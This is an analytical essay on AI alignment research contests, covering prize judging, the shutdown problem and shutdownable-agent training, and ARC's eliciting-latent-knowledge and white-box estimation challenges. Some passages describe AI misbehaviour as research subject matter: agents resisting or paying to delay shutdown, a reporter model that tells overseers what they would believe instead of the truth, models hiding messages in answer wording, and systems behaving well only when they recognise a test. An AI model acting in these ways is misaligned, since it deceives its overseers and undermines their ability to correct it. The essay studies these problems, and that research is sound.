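A reader soon noticed that the official rules disagreed with the website about the deadline, the length of an entry, the number of entries allowed per person and the judges. The organisers had posted an old version of the rules by mistake, and they told people to follow the website, which asked for 500 words. The old version included a marking scheme. About ten students were to mark the entries without seeing the authors' names, and entries scoring at least 85 would go to a panel of senior researchers. Half the marks were for explaining how the proposal dealt with a core problem or otherwise advanced the field, a quarter for showing an understanding of the problem, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations.

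The scheme gives judges much more guidance than the single word "subjectively", but it does not require them to decide whether the proposal would work. Leaving this out was probably wise, because nobody could have decided it from 500 words, though it means an entry could earn full marks and still be wrong.

The contest received 118 entries. In July 2023, *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* listed seven main prizes totalling $61,000. The largest prize was $16,000, far below the advertised maximum. The organisers also mentioned five further awards of $1,000 but listed six recipients, one of whom chose to stay anonymous.

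The judges' published comments show that entries could win despite clear weaknesses. Wentworth wrote that the $11,000 winner on goal misgeneralisation had an unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem, though the proposal "isn't particularly promising". He said the idea in a $5,000 winner was new to him but had little technical development. Rewarding such entries fit the organisers' aim of finding promising people, but it made the contest partly a test of the entrants, which is normally a grantmaker's job.

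The two largest prizes on the shutdown problem went to entries with proofs. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for showing that two reasonable-sounding conditions cannot both hold. The first is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one that serves its goal better. The second is that the agent prefers an action that does better than its alternative whether or not shutdown happens. Snyder described four actions over which the two conditions together give the agent circular preferences. Anyone can check the argument, but the judge, Nate Soares, still had to decide how useful it was. He expected it to help people analyse other proposals by making them identify which condition each proposal gives up.

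Elliott Thornley won the $16,000 prize, also on Soares's recommendation, partly for theorems more general than those in a 2015 paper on which Soares was first author. Soares was therefore unusually well qualified to see what the new theorems added, but he also had a personal interest in the line of research they extended. In a field this small, a funder who excluded judges with such an interest might exclude most of the competent ones.

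### How the panel looked from outside

Some readers complained about the panel before any entries arrived. One skimmed the publication records of the four judges listed at the time and thought they had one first-author paper at a top machine-learning conference among them. This commenter argued that it would look to an outsider as though the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find a senior researcher who took its ideas seriously.

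Sam Bowman, who was helping to run the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed that the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and a panel from a small community would look "pretty fishy to established researchers". He expected the judging to be fair but thought the harm to the field's reputation might offset much of the benefit. He said his own contest raised some of the same concerns but had a more precise marking scheme, a larger panel and outside reviewers.

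The organisers answered that they had chosen judges for their knowledge of the two problems, which very few people had worked on, and that established researchers were not the main audience. They would have preferred measurable criteria, but thought nobody had yet defined the core problems well enough.

A researcher who had written several papers on corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) made a more serious objection. He associated two judges with the belief that only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, which he called a minority view, and wondered how they would treat less radical proposals. He also thought that papers with mathematical proofs had already solved most of the technical side of the shutdown problem, and that the real difficulty was making companies use the solutions. Under the marking scheme, an entrant who agreed with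 him might have lost marks for not understanding the problem.

Adding famous professors to the panel might have satisfied Bowman without addressing the disagreement, which was about what the problem was. The organisers had already decided that when they chose the questions and the judges.

Criteria can also discourage dissent unintentionally. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* closely examines the rules of a contest for criticism of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. It argues that the wording, mostly through its general tone, encouraged critics to stay within the movement's assumptions and soften their attacks.

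A panel has an easier task when the funder wants to know only whether an entry changes the funder's mind, because the funder is the best authority on its own opinions. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes such a contest, which sought considerations that might change the organisation's views on when very powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. Even so, a commenter noted that people seemed surprised by the results, and that only one of the six winning entries had been on the commenter's radar.

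### What became of the winning entry

Thornley's entry is the easiest to follow up. Thornley proposed training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down, while still preferring to do well in whatever time they have. Such an agent would not accept even a small loss to delay its shutdown.

In a later journal paper, Thornley expected a solution to need conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that agents meeting them can be shut down, and a method of training agents to meet them. The contest entry had already sketched all three. *The Shutdown Problem* then presented a shorter version of the proposal, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) includes a proof that, under further conditions, such agents behave roughly as if they could not affect when they are shut down.

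Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, then tested the training method. They placed simple agents in small grids containing coins and a button that delays shutdown. Pressing the button lengthens the run and usually lets the agent reach different coins. Each agent plays the same grid many times without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward is multiplied by a factor that falls when it repeats a run length. On the *i*-th attempt the factor is λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*), where λ is a number below 1, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, and *k* is the number of lengths available.

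Suppose there are two run lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by about 1.11. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

The agents learned to do this fairly well in grids they had not seen. They scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between lengths, and they collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available to them than ordinary agents did. A fine-tuned language model scored 0.96 for randomness and collected everything available. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* includes a harder test, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training reduced the average probability that they would pay from 0.62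 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in another.

The idea the judges ranked highest led to a testable method with encouraging results, which is evidence that they chose well. That evidence took almost three years to appear and comes from systems far too weak to seriously resist shutdown. It also concerns only the winning idea. If one of the 111 entries that won no main prize contained an equally good idea, its author had less encouragement to develop it.

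### How often two panels agree

An organiser could learn about the losing entries by having a second panel judge every submission independently. Nobody did this for either alignment contest, but the NeurIPS conference has done it twice.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisited an experiment they ran as programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. Two separate committees reviewed the same 166 papers and disagreed on 43 of them (25.9%). Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers, and the two agreed on only about half of the papers that each accepted.

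The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, which produced the 77% agreement that Leike cited as evidence that evaluation is easy. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, again found that about half the list of accepted papers would change if a different committee chose it. On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. A contest organiser with only one panel would have taken that unanimity to mean the answer was clear.

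The committees agreed much less about the top papers. They chose 29 and 25 papers for a talk or special notice, and only three papers were on both lists, barely better than chance. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the committees also considered how many people would find a paper interesting, which may be more subjective than its quality. But a prize jury also makes choices of this kind. The AI Alignment Awards gave main prizes to 6% of entries, closer to the 3% that these committees singled out than to the quarter that they accepted.

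Some of the disagreement may come from the work itself. Beygelzimer and colleagues also report a survey in which authors ranked their own papers. Co-authors disagreed about the relative merit of their joint papers around a third of the time, even though they knew the papers as well as anyone could.

Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts seven years later. Lower scores went with fewer citations among rejected papers, but there was no significant correlation among the 414 accepted papers. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and a correlation is harder to detect among papers that all scored well. The result is still relevant to prizes, because a jury mostly has to choose among entries that look good.

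The best figure for alignment work is the 77% agreement in *TASTE*, but it leaves out judgements the experts were unsure of, which a contest jury that has to name a winner cannot do. The figure also comes from comparing two proposals at a time, so we cannot infer from it how often two juries would agree on the best of a hundred.

Organisers can estimate how noisy the judging is without running a contest twice. *The Review Lottery* (2026) uses ordinary review records from ICLR, another machine-learning conference, to simulate the decisions of two committees. With three reviewers per paper, the simulation reproduced the 23.0% disagreement that NeurIPS found in 2021. A contest could make a similar estimate if its judges recorded separate scores before talking to one another.

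### What judging errors cost

A simple model shows how much a funder loses when judges make mistakes. Suppose 40 people enter, as in the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, and the quality of their entries follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best entry then has an expected quality of about 2.16.

The judge sees only a score, which is the quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The scores are more spread out than the qualities, with a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), so the highest score is on average 2.16 × √(1 + σ²). But only a fraction of a high score, 1/(1 + σ²), reflects quality on average, and the rest is luck. Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the winner:

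2.16 / √(1 + σ²)

If the panel's errors vary as much as the entries' quality does, the winner's expected quality is 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and two or three of the 40 entries would typically be better than that. If the errors vary twice as much, the winner's expected quality is 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, and six or seven entries would typically be better. The panel still does far better than a lottery, which would give an expected quality equal to the mean.

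Several judges can do better than one by averaging their scores. If *m* judges make independent errors, σ² in the formula becomes σ²/*m*. However, judges who trained together or share a theory of alignment may make the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove. The last row of the table assumes that half of the error variance is common to the whole panel.

| Expected quality of the winner | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges | 10 judges |
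|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors vary as much as quality | 1.53 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.06 |
| Errors vary twice as much | 0.97 | 1.41 | 1.61 | 1.83 |
| Errors vary twice as much, half shared | 0.97 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.21 |

If judges' errors are independent, going from one judge to three is well worth the money. If half the error is shared, even an unlimited number of judges would raise the figure only to 1.25, and an organiser would gain more from adding one judge with a different background than from adding several more of the same kind.

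The first row seems the realistic one, because Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after correcting for generous and harsh markers, came from opinions peculiar to the individual reviewer. If those opinions had been independent, the average scores of two three-reviewer committees should have had a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which corresponds to a winner of about 1.60 in a contest with 40 entries, only slightly better than with a single judge in the first row.

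One possible reason is that reviewers in the same committee influenced one another, so discussion made them agree without making them more accurate. Discussion did not help much in the 2021 data, where the correlation between the committees' scores rose only from 0.575 when authors first saw their reviews to 0.586 at the end.

### Entries written to please the panel

The model also overstates how reliable judges are, because it treats their errors as accidental. Entrants cause some of these errors by tailoring their work to the judges. People who want to win will read the judges' earlier writing, adopt their vocabulary and choose problems the judges already care about. The AI Alignment Prize sent feedback to early entrants, which helped them improve their work and also showed them what the judges liked.

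Suppose entries vary as much in their appeal to the panel as in their quality, and both count equally towards the score. If appeal and quality are unrelated and there are no other errors, the winner's expected quality falls from 2.16 to 1.53. Adding judges does not help, because the same things appeal to all of them. If entrants also neglect substance to work on presentation, so that the correlation between appeal and quality is −0.5, the winner's expected quality falls to 1.08. The judges in this example agree perfectly, so an organiser who used agreement to check the judging would find nothing wrong.

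Blind marking helps prevent judges from rewarding a famous name, but it does not hide an entry's style or assumptions. In a small field, a judge can often guess from these who wrote it.

### When entries cost almost nothing to write

AI models have made it much easier to write an entry that looks competent, which is a particular problem for contests. Under the old marking scheme of the AI Alignment Awards, three quarters of the marks were for the ability to "articulate" how a proposal addressed the problem or what its limitations were. In 2022, someone who could do that in 500 words had probably thought about the subject, but a language model can now do it for any proposal, good or bad.

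Suppose that, in the earlier example, 360 AI-written entries join the 40 written by people. The AI-written entries are one standard deviation worse on average but polished enough to score as well, and the judge's errors vary as much as quality does. An AI-written entry would then win nine times out of ten, and the winner's expected quality would fall from 1.53 to about 1.20. If three judges each spend an hour on every entry, total reading time would rise from 120 hours to 1,200.

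The result assumes that the AI-written entries are worse. If they were as good as the others, the winner's expected quality would rise to about 2.10, because the judges would have more good work to choose from. Either way, the organisers would have to pay for ten times as much reading.

As submissions grow, conferences recruit more reviewers from the people who submit papers. NeurIPS had more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers for 9,122 papers in 2021. A contest with three or four senior judges cannot recruit its entrants as judges, because they may be beginners and are competing for the same prize money.

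Organisers could screen entries in two stages, as the AI Alignment Awards did with four junior researchers in the first round and three senior ones in the second. This saves the senior judges' time, but they never see a good entry that the junior judges misunderstand, and unusual ideas are probably the easiest to misunderstand. Limiting each person to one entry, as the AI Alignment Prize did in its last round, would take less work. Entrants would have to choose their best idea themselves, though they could still enter under several names.

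## How the ELK contest judged proposals by counterexample

The judges of the AI Alignment Prize and the AI Alignment Awards had to form an opinion of how good each entry was. ARC's ELK contest, held between those two in early 2022, used a narrower test. ARC had published a list of objections that had defeated earlier ideas about ELK, and an entry won if it withstood all of them, even if the judges then thought of a new objection that defeated it.

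### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, where an AI operates locks and traps to protect a diamond. The main part of the AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of the predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose predicted video this second model rates highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the video.

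This goes wrong if some sequence of actions lets a thief take the diamond and leave a photograph of it in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, but the predictor must contain information about the photograph to predict what the camera would show. Solving ELK means training the AI to use that information when asked whether the diamond is still there.

The obvious method is to add a second output, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. People would train it on simple cases, where they are sure what happened, and hope that it also gave true answers in cases they could not follow. But this training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor has calculated about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the video would believe. The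 two give the same answers on all the training data, because people can tell what happened in those cases. When a photograph hides the theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Human mistakes make the problem worse. If the people writing the training answers get 10 of 10,000 cases wrong, the direct translator loses marks on those 10, while the human simulator repeats the mistakes and gets full marks.

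Penalising complicated reporters is meant to favour a direct translator, on the assumption that it only has to look up something the predictor has already worked out. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) explains ARC's objection. A predictor might track individual atoms, so finding the diamond would mean looking up each of its atoms. Translation could then be more complicated than imitating a person, and the penalty would favour the human simulator.

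### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues test ideas like these with a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it might fail, including how the predictor represents the world. The builder says what a good reporter would do there, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the situation is implausible or contradictory. If that argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new situation; otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

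For example, a builder might ask one person to operate the vault and try to fool the people watching, then train the reporter on what the operator knows happened. A reporter that imitated the people watching would do badly whenever the operator fooled them. The breaker responds by describing a reporter that imitates a much more thorough observer. If people could think of a hundred software flaws for the operator to exploit, this observer would check all hundred. The reporter would do as well in training as a direct translator, but it would miss a theft that relied on physics no human understood.

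The breaker only has to show that the bad case could happen, not that it is likely. But the reporter's mistake must be clear, meaning that the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong. Answering that a stolen diamond is still in the room qualifies, but an answer people would have to argue about does not. This makes it much easier for two judges to agree that a counterexample succeeds.

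ARC chose such a strict standard partly because it feared that a method that works on AI systems about as capable as people would fail soon after the systems improved, before anyone could replace it. The standard also saves time, because researchers can reject a proposal by thinking of one simple case where it fails, without training anything. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, argued similarly in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that alignment theorists could easily spend years on insights that only seemed important, and that rejecting an idea as soon as anyone found a way for it to fail gave them something closer to daily feedback.

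Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the public took the role of the builder. Entrants had to assume the worst about several things at once. For instance, direct translation might take any amount of computation while imitating a person took little, and there might be no action anyone could take after a theft that would reveal something was wrong. A strategy qualified if it worked under all these assumptions, or if the entrant showed that some of them were impossible or inconsistent.

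ARC promised $5,000 for any proposal that cleared this bar. It offered $50,000 for one that it had not considered and that either seemed promising enough or would take a new idea to break. Entrants could win amounts in between for finding their own counterexamples or clarifying the problem. ARC could add to its list of counterexamples during the contest, and later entries had to handle the new ones, so an idea that would have won in January might win nothing in February.

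### One winning entry, move by move

Sam Marks won $20,000, the top of the range that ARC eventually paid. The proposal begins with a thief who raises a screen showing a film of the untouched room in front of the camera. If the screen takes a second to go up, anyone watching will notice. Suppose the thief takes a second to raise it on the first attempt and halves the time on each later one. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second. Suppose this is the first attempt fast enough to fit between two frames of the video.

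Marks's strategy was to penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world has changed only a little. In an example where the thief gets the diamond on every attempt, a direct translator reports the theft on both the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost nothing about the world has changed between them. A human simulator reports the theft on the first nine attempts, then abruptly switches to reporting that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

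Using this penalty in training requires a definition of a small change in the world. The simplest is a small difference between the predictor's activations, the numbers inside the network, in two situations. If *z* and *z′* are the activations in those situations and *r*(*z*) is the reporter's answer about the diamond's position given *z*, one version of the penalty would be the size of *r*(*z*) − *r*(*z′*), applied only when *z* and *z′* are close together.

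ARC, as the breaker, imagined a predictor that stores its information as sentences. Adding the word "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" might change only a few activations, but the new sentence describes a completely different world. The good reporter, a direct translator, would be penalized because its answers would have to change abruptly, while a human simulator could change its answers more smoothly.

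The builder might reply that the predictor should learn to store its information more smoothly. ARC doubted that a smooth representation always exists, and noted that the properties someone might use to enforce smoothness can themselves change abruptly. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a wall, and so greatly change where it is a few seconds later. ARC knew of no definition of smoothness that avoided the problem.

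Marks won because ARC had to find a new counterexample. The same counterexample showed that the proposal did not solve ELK.

### Deciding whether an objection is new

ARC still had to judge whether each entry required a new objection, and this was often less clear. The most popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as guessing the predictor's activations, in the hope that true answers would be especially useful. But a reporter could also help by passing hidden messages, for example by varying the wording of its answers without changing their meaning.

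ARC considered such simple codes always available, so proposals they defeated got an honourable mention worth $1,000. Some entrants blocked these codes by limiting the possible answers and requiring them to be consistent with one another. ARC then had to imagine subtler codes, hidden in facts that nothing on camera could settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption and paid full prizes. The difference of at least $4,000 therefore depended on ARC's opinion of how much it had to assume to find a counterexample.

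Another group of entries limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. The counterexample to this idea was technically different from one in ARC's original report but had the same structure, and ARC was unsure whether such a proposal deserved a prize. ARC didn't have to settle this for most of these entries, because they included other ideas and needed a more complex counterexample. This is a weakness in the rule, since entrants could improve their chances by combining several ideas, even if none of them was good.

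An entrant whose proposal had received only an honourable mention argued publicly that ARC's counterexample did not apply to it. An ARC researcher replied that the organisers might have misunderstood the proposal, and asked how it would work in detail. After several exchanges, the researcher agreed that it seemed more promising than the proposals that hidden messages could defeat, but sketched a different objection. This objection resembled an older one and was not yet precise. ARC had already apologised for mistakes it had probably made and said it did not have time to correct them.

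The dispute shows that the criterion was not fully checkable, because ARC and the entrant read the same document differently. But they could discuss what the training would do in a specific case, and this brought them closer to agreement. When a contest rewards whatever the judges find valuable, losing entrants have much less they can dispute.

### What ARC got for its money

According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the judges evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people by mid-January and paid $70,000. Karnofsky's proposals would have won another $15,000, but he was ineligible as an ARC board member. ARC's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. The main prizes averaged about $7,800 and went to roughly 16% of proposals, compared with 6% in the AI Alignment Awards.

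ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples new to its researchers. But most explored approaches that ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how much they would overlap. Of the 29 credits ARC gives to people or teams under the main families of winning proposals, 16 are for making the reporter useful to another AI. ARC described a counterexample to each of these families, although in one case it was unsure whether the bad reporter could do the necessary computation.

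ARC paid for much the same idea many times, so the contest would have been a poor way for a funder to get new ideas. The overlap is more encouraging for a funder looking for people, because it means outsiders could reach ideas that ARC's own researchers had reached.

Mark Xu of ARC said afterwards that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick but had not uncovered any core obstacle. Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem in the worst case at perhaps one in three.

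The rule can also favour a proposal that most people would consider worse. Suppose proposal A fails only in a bizarre situation that is on ARC's list, while proposal B fails in half of all realistic situations, for a reason nobody has written down. A wins nothing and B wins $5,000. Someone who thought A's bizarre situation would never arise could argue the point, but ARC wrote the list and would also judge the argument. Astral Codex Ten warns that many of ARC's objections will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre", and explains that ARC wanted to maximise the number of pessimistic assumptions needed to make a proposal fail. ARC said that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

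The list also took months to produce. ARC could give reasons for rejecting entries because its researchers had already spent that time attacking their own ideas. A funder who wanted to use the same rule for another alignment problem would first have to pay for similar work or find a group that had already done it. The contest therefore fits Christiano's view that checking is easier than producing, but only for people who have studied the problem closely. It does not show that experts from different schools would have found the same flaws, because everyone who judged the entries shared ARC's approach.

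### Hours spent and lessons learned

Karnofsky wrote that the contest was mostly a way to find people ARC might hire, at a time when ARC consisted of Christiano and Xu. ARC's rules also listed teaching as a major purpose and invited "dumb" questions. These aims help explain why ARC paid so many people for proposals that it could defeat.

Karnofsky has almost no formal technical education, though he had talked about AI safety with Christiano and others for years. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals. He did not think they were substantive progress on alignment, but he had wanted to understand ARC's report well enough to find fault with it, and felt that he had. An experienced researcher reported spending about five hours on the report and one hour on a proposal and a counterexample to it.

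In a comment on Karnofsky's post, an ARC employee suggested a rough test of talent based on how long someone took to produce a decent proposal. Someone with a technical degree who was new to alignment might be a good fit for the work if they took about 30 hours, including the reading. For someone who had already thought a lot about alignment, the figure was two to eight hours. The employee added that slower people might be good researchers too.

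Cotra, who had helped write the report but did not work at ARC, guessed that she would have needed about 20 hours to enter and would have had an even chance of winning $5,000. That is an expected $125 an hour, not counting the larger prizes. If every entry had taken 20 hours, ARC's payments would have averaged about $70 an hour. Cotra often talked to Christiano, so her chances were probably better than most people's.

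A checkable criterion is less useful to entrants who cannot tell whether they have met it. Karnofsky expected most entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. A machine-learning engineer thought of two strategies within two hours of starting to read. They came so easily that the engineer suspected a misunderstanding and did not want to waste ARC's time by submitting them, but ARC asked to see them anyway.

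ARC promised to try to answer rough outlines with a short verdict, such as that an idea qualified or needed to be clearer. One prizewinner, who had joined LessWrong about a month earlier, wrote under *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the award made them want to try harder. But a pseudonymous entrant considering a career change received only brief comments, none about the analysis itself, and got no reply to a follow-up message. This entrant had hoped to learn whether the analysis was any good, and eventually posted the whole entry on LessWrong to ask strangers. With 197 proposals and only two researchers at ARC, some entrants were bound to get less explanation than the counterexample rule made possible.

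Another reader hesitated to start because the rules at the time allowed ARC to close the contest early. The final rules set a fixed closing date of 15 February.

ARC's willingness to publish ideas during the contest also raised the question of how to share credit. When ARC announced the contest, it gave four retroactive awards, totaling $11,000, for existing proposals. One recipient, commenting on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, estimated that they would have been only half as likely to think of the winning idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. The recipient divided the money using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. Viteri's comment adds nothing if it comes first, because it would not have won by itself, and half the value of the prize if it comes second. The average is a quarter, so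 the recipient asked ARC to give Viteri 25% of the award. Viteri later won $10,000 for a separate proposal.

### Work on ELK since the contest

When ARC announced its 2026 contest, whose entries are scored by a program, it described its earlier prizes as "either more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". It did not name the ELK contest, but ELK was the focus of its research in 2022, so it presumably meant that this contest was "more pedagogical".

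After the contest, ARC published a paper on formalising the presumption of independence, the practice of treating quantities as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC called this problem central to its approach to ELK. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* reuses the diamond example, where the aim is to distinguish cases where the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where someone will tamper with the cameras. Anomaly detection here means noticing when a model reaches a familiar prediction for an unfamiliar reason. The research group EleutherAI also took up the problem. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, it described ELK as capturing a core difficulty in alignment and looked for alternatives to simply asking a model what it thinks.

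By 2026 ARC had moved to a more basic problem, estimating a neural network's average output from its weights. It eventually wants to answer questions such as whether an AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. As with the question about the diamond, a capable system's visible behaviour might not reveal the answer. ARC is starting with networks whose weights are random, and describes even this step as incomplete. It still has to extend the methods to trained networks, and none of this work is a worst-case solution to ELK. But ARC can now find out whether a new method is better by measuring its error, without having to invent a counterexample.

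## What contestants do with a stated score

ARC's researchers had to read every ELK proposal themselves. In the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC and AIcrowd opened in June 2026, a program ranks the entries by a published formula. The contest is a good test of Goodhart's law because ARC said beforehand what kind of method it expected to do best, and because some entrants publicly explained how they pursued the score.

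### Predicting a network without running it

Entrants write a program that estimates a neural network's average output from its weights. In Phase 1, which ran from 18 June to 31 July, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. The weights and inputs are random, and the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ranking depends on how well the program estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer.

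The obvious method is sampling, or running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. The organisers calculate the reference answers this way. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), they use about 15,000 times the computation allowed to each entrant.

For a single neuron with one input, a program can calculate the average output without trying any inputs. If the weight is *w*, the average is |*w*|/√(2π), or about 0.4 × |*w*|, so a weight of 2 gives about 0.80. But the formula relies on the input being normally distributed, and the signals leaving the first layer are not. A program that extends this approach through 32 layers has to approximate at each layer, and the errors build up.

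ARC calls methods of this kind "mechanistic" because they work from the network's structure and avoid sampling. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) describes one that never runs the network and is more accurate than sampling when the network is wide. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, which is why ARC wanted outside help.

*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) makes the connection with alignment clearer. It describes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector", a program that marks an AI system's output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average mark is then the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the system to reduce it. Sampling measures small probabilities poorly. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million trial runs have a 99.9% chance of finding nothing wrong. A capable system might also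 recognise a test and behave well during it. ARC hopes that a method based on the weights could avoid both problems, though people disagree about whether random networks are the right place to start.

Entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote that it ultimately wanted the best-performing algorithm but strongly expected the best possible one to be mechanistic. It therefore used accuracy as a proxy for progress on mechanistic methods.

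### Why the number of samples cancels out

Anyone with enough computing power could get an accurate answer by sampling, so the contest limits computation. AIcrowd's software, flopscope, counts a program's arithmetic operations, and in Phase 1 each program could use 272 billion per network. Running the network once takes about 4.2 million operations, two for each of the 65,536 weights in each of the 32 layers, so the budget is enough for about 65,000 samples.

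The score, which entrants try to make as low as possible, is

error × max(0.1, *C*/*B*)

where the error is the average squared difference from the reference answers, *C* is the computation used and *B* is the budget. The floor of 0.1 is there for a good reason. Without it, a program that did no computation and guessed zero every time would get a perfect score.

For a program that only samples, the error is *V*/*n*, where *n* is the number of samples and *V* depends on how much the network's output varies. If each sample costs *c* operations, the computation is *c* × *n*. Above the floor, the score is

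(*V*/*n*) × (*cn*/*B*) = *Vc*/*B*

and *n* has disappeared. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, surveyed the methods that entrants had published. (The name is the forum handle of a security engineer who also took part.) An earlier version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, credits this observation to an entrant called amalgonim. Another entrant, qi_zhang5, estimated *V* at about 0.0405, which gives the figures below.

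| Samples | Share of budget | Multiplier | Error (ten-millionths) | Score (ten-millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,250 | 5% | 0.1 | 125 | 12.5 |
| 6,500 | 10% | 0.1 | 62 | 6.2 |
| 32,500 | 50% | 0.5 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| 65,000 | 100% | 1 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

A program that takes 65,000 samples is ten times as accurate as one that takes 6,500, but the two get the same score. Plain sampling scored about 6.5, close to the prediction.

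A contestant who relies on sampling can therefore reduce only *V* or *c*. Reducing *V* takes some mathematics, such as choosing inputs that are more informative than random ones. Reducing *c* means doing the same arithmetic with less compute. The formula treats the two alike, so a 10% reduction in either improves the score by 10%. The largest gain on amalgonim's list, a factor of 2.00, came from storing numbers at half the usual precision, which the meter counts at half the usual rate. The best choice of inputs improved the score by a factor of 1.73, and nothing else on the list improved it by much more than 5%.

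A more accurate program can get a worse score. An entrant called omer_kiraz used evenly spread inputs and found that increasing them from 20,000 to 40,000 cut the error by 42%. But it roughly doubled the computation, and the score was 15% worse.

The floor puts methods that use very little compute at a disadvantage, and mechanistic methods can be among them. Suppose one uses 1% of the budget. The same compute would allow 650 samples, which would give an error of about 620 in the table's units. If the mechanistic method is ten times as accurate, its error is 62 and its score is 6.2, the same as plain sampling's. An early description of the contest, AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, set the floor at 0.5, which would have required the method to be 50 times as accurate to tie.

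An experiment by keenanpepper, another entrant, suggests that this effect occurs in practice. keenanpepper gave a mechanistic program the true averages and correlations at every layer, which no real entry could know. With equal compute, the program was 4.7 times as accurate as sampling, but jamesrahenry reports that this improved the score only by a factor of 1.4 to 2.0.

### Four ways a measure can fail

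David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) develops the classification that had won Garrabrant an AI Alignment Prize. It distinguishes four ways in which a measure can stop tracking its goal.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so the entry with the best score got there partly by luck. In extremal Goodhart, the measure tracks the goal under ordinary conditions but not under unusual ones. In causal Goodhart, progress towards the goal improves the measure, but so does something else, which people can pursue instead. In adversarial Goodhart, people with aims of their own learn what the measure is and exploit it.

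Storing numbers at half precision lowers the score by making the arithmetic take less computation. A better understanding of the network should also lower the score, but this does so without improving that understanding. Contestants didn't have to break a rule or get lucky to get this gain.

### The methods that did well

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reported that the best-performing methods in Phase 1 had tended to be variations of sampling. skye_nygaard (2026) describes one in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*. In these networks, doubling every input doubles every output, so an exact formula can handle the input's length and only its direction needs sampling. Random directions leave gaps and clusters, so skye_nygaard used a fixed set of 66,048 directions, spread as evenly as possible, and got a score of 1.55,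 about 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

The collection of inputs is the same for every network, so choosing it requires no knowledge of the weights. ARC hoped to learn how to work out a network's behaviour from its weights, but this program ran the network on well-chosen inputs without analysing it.

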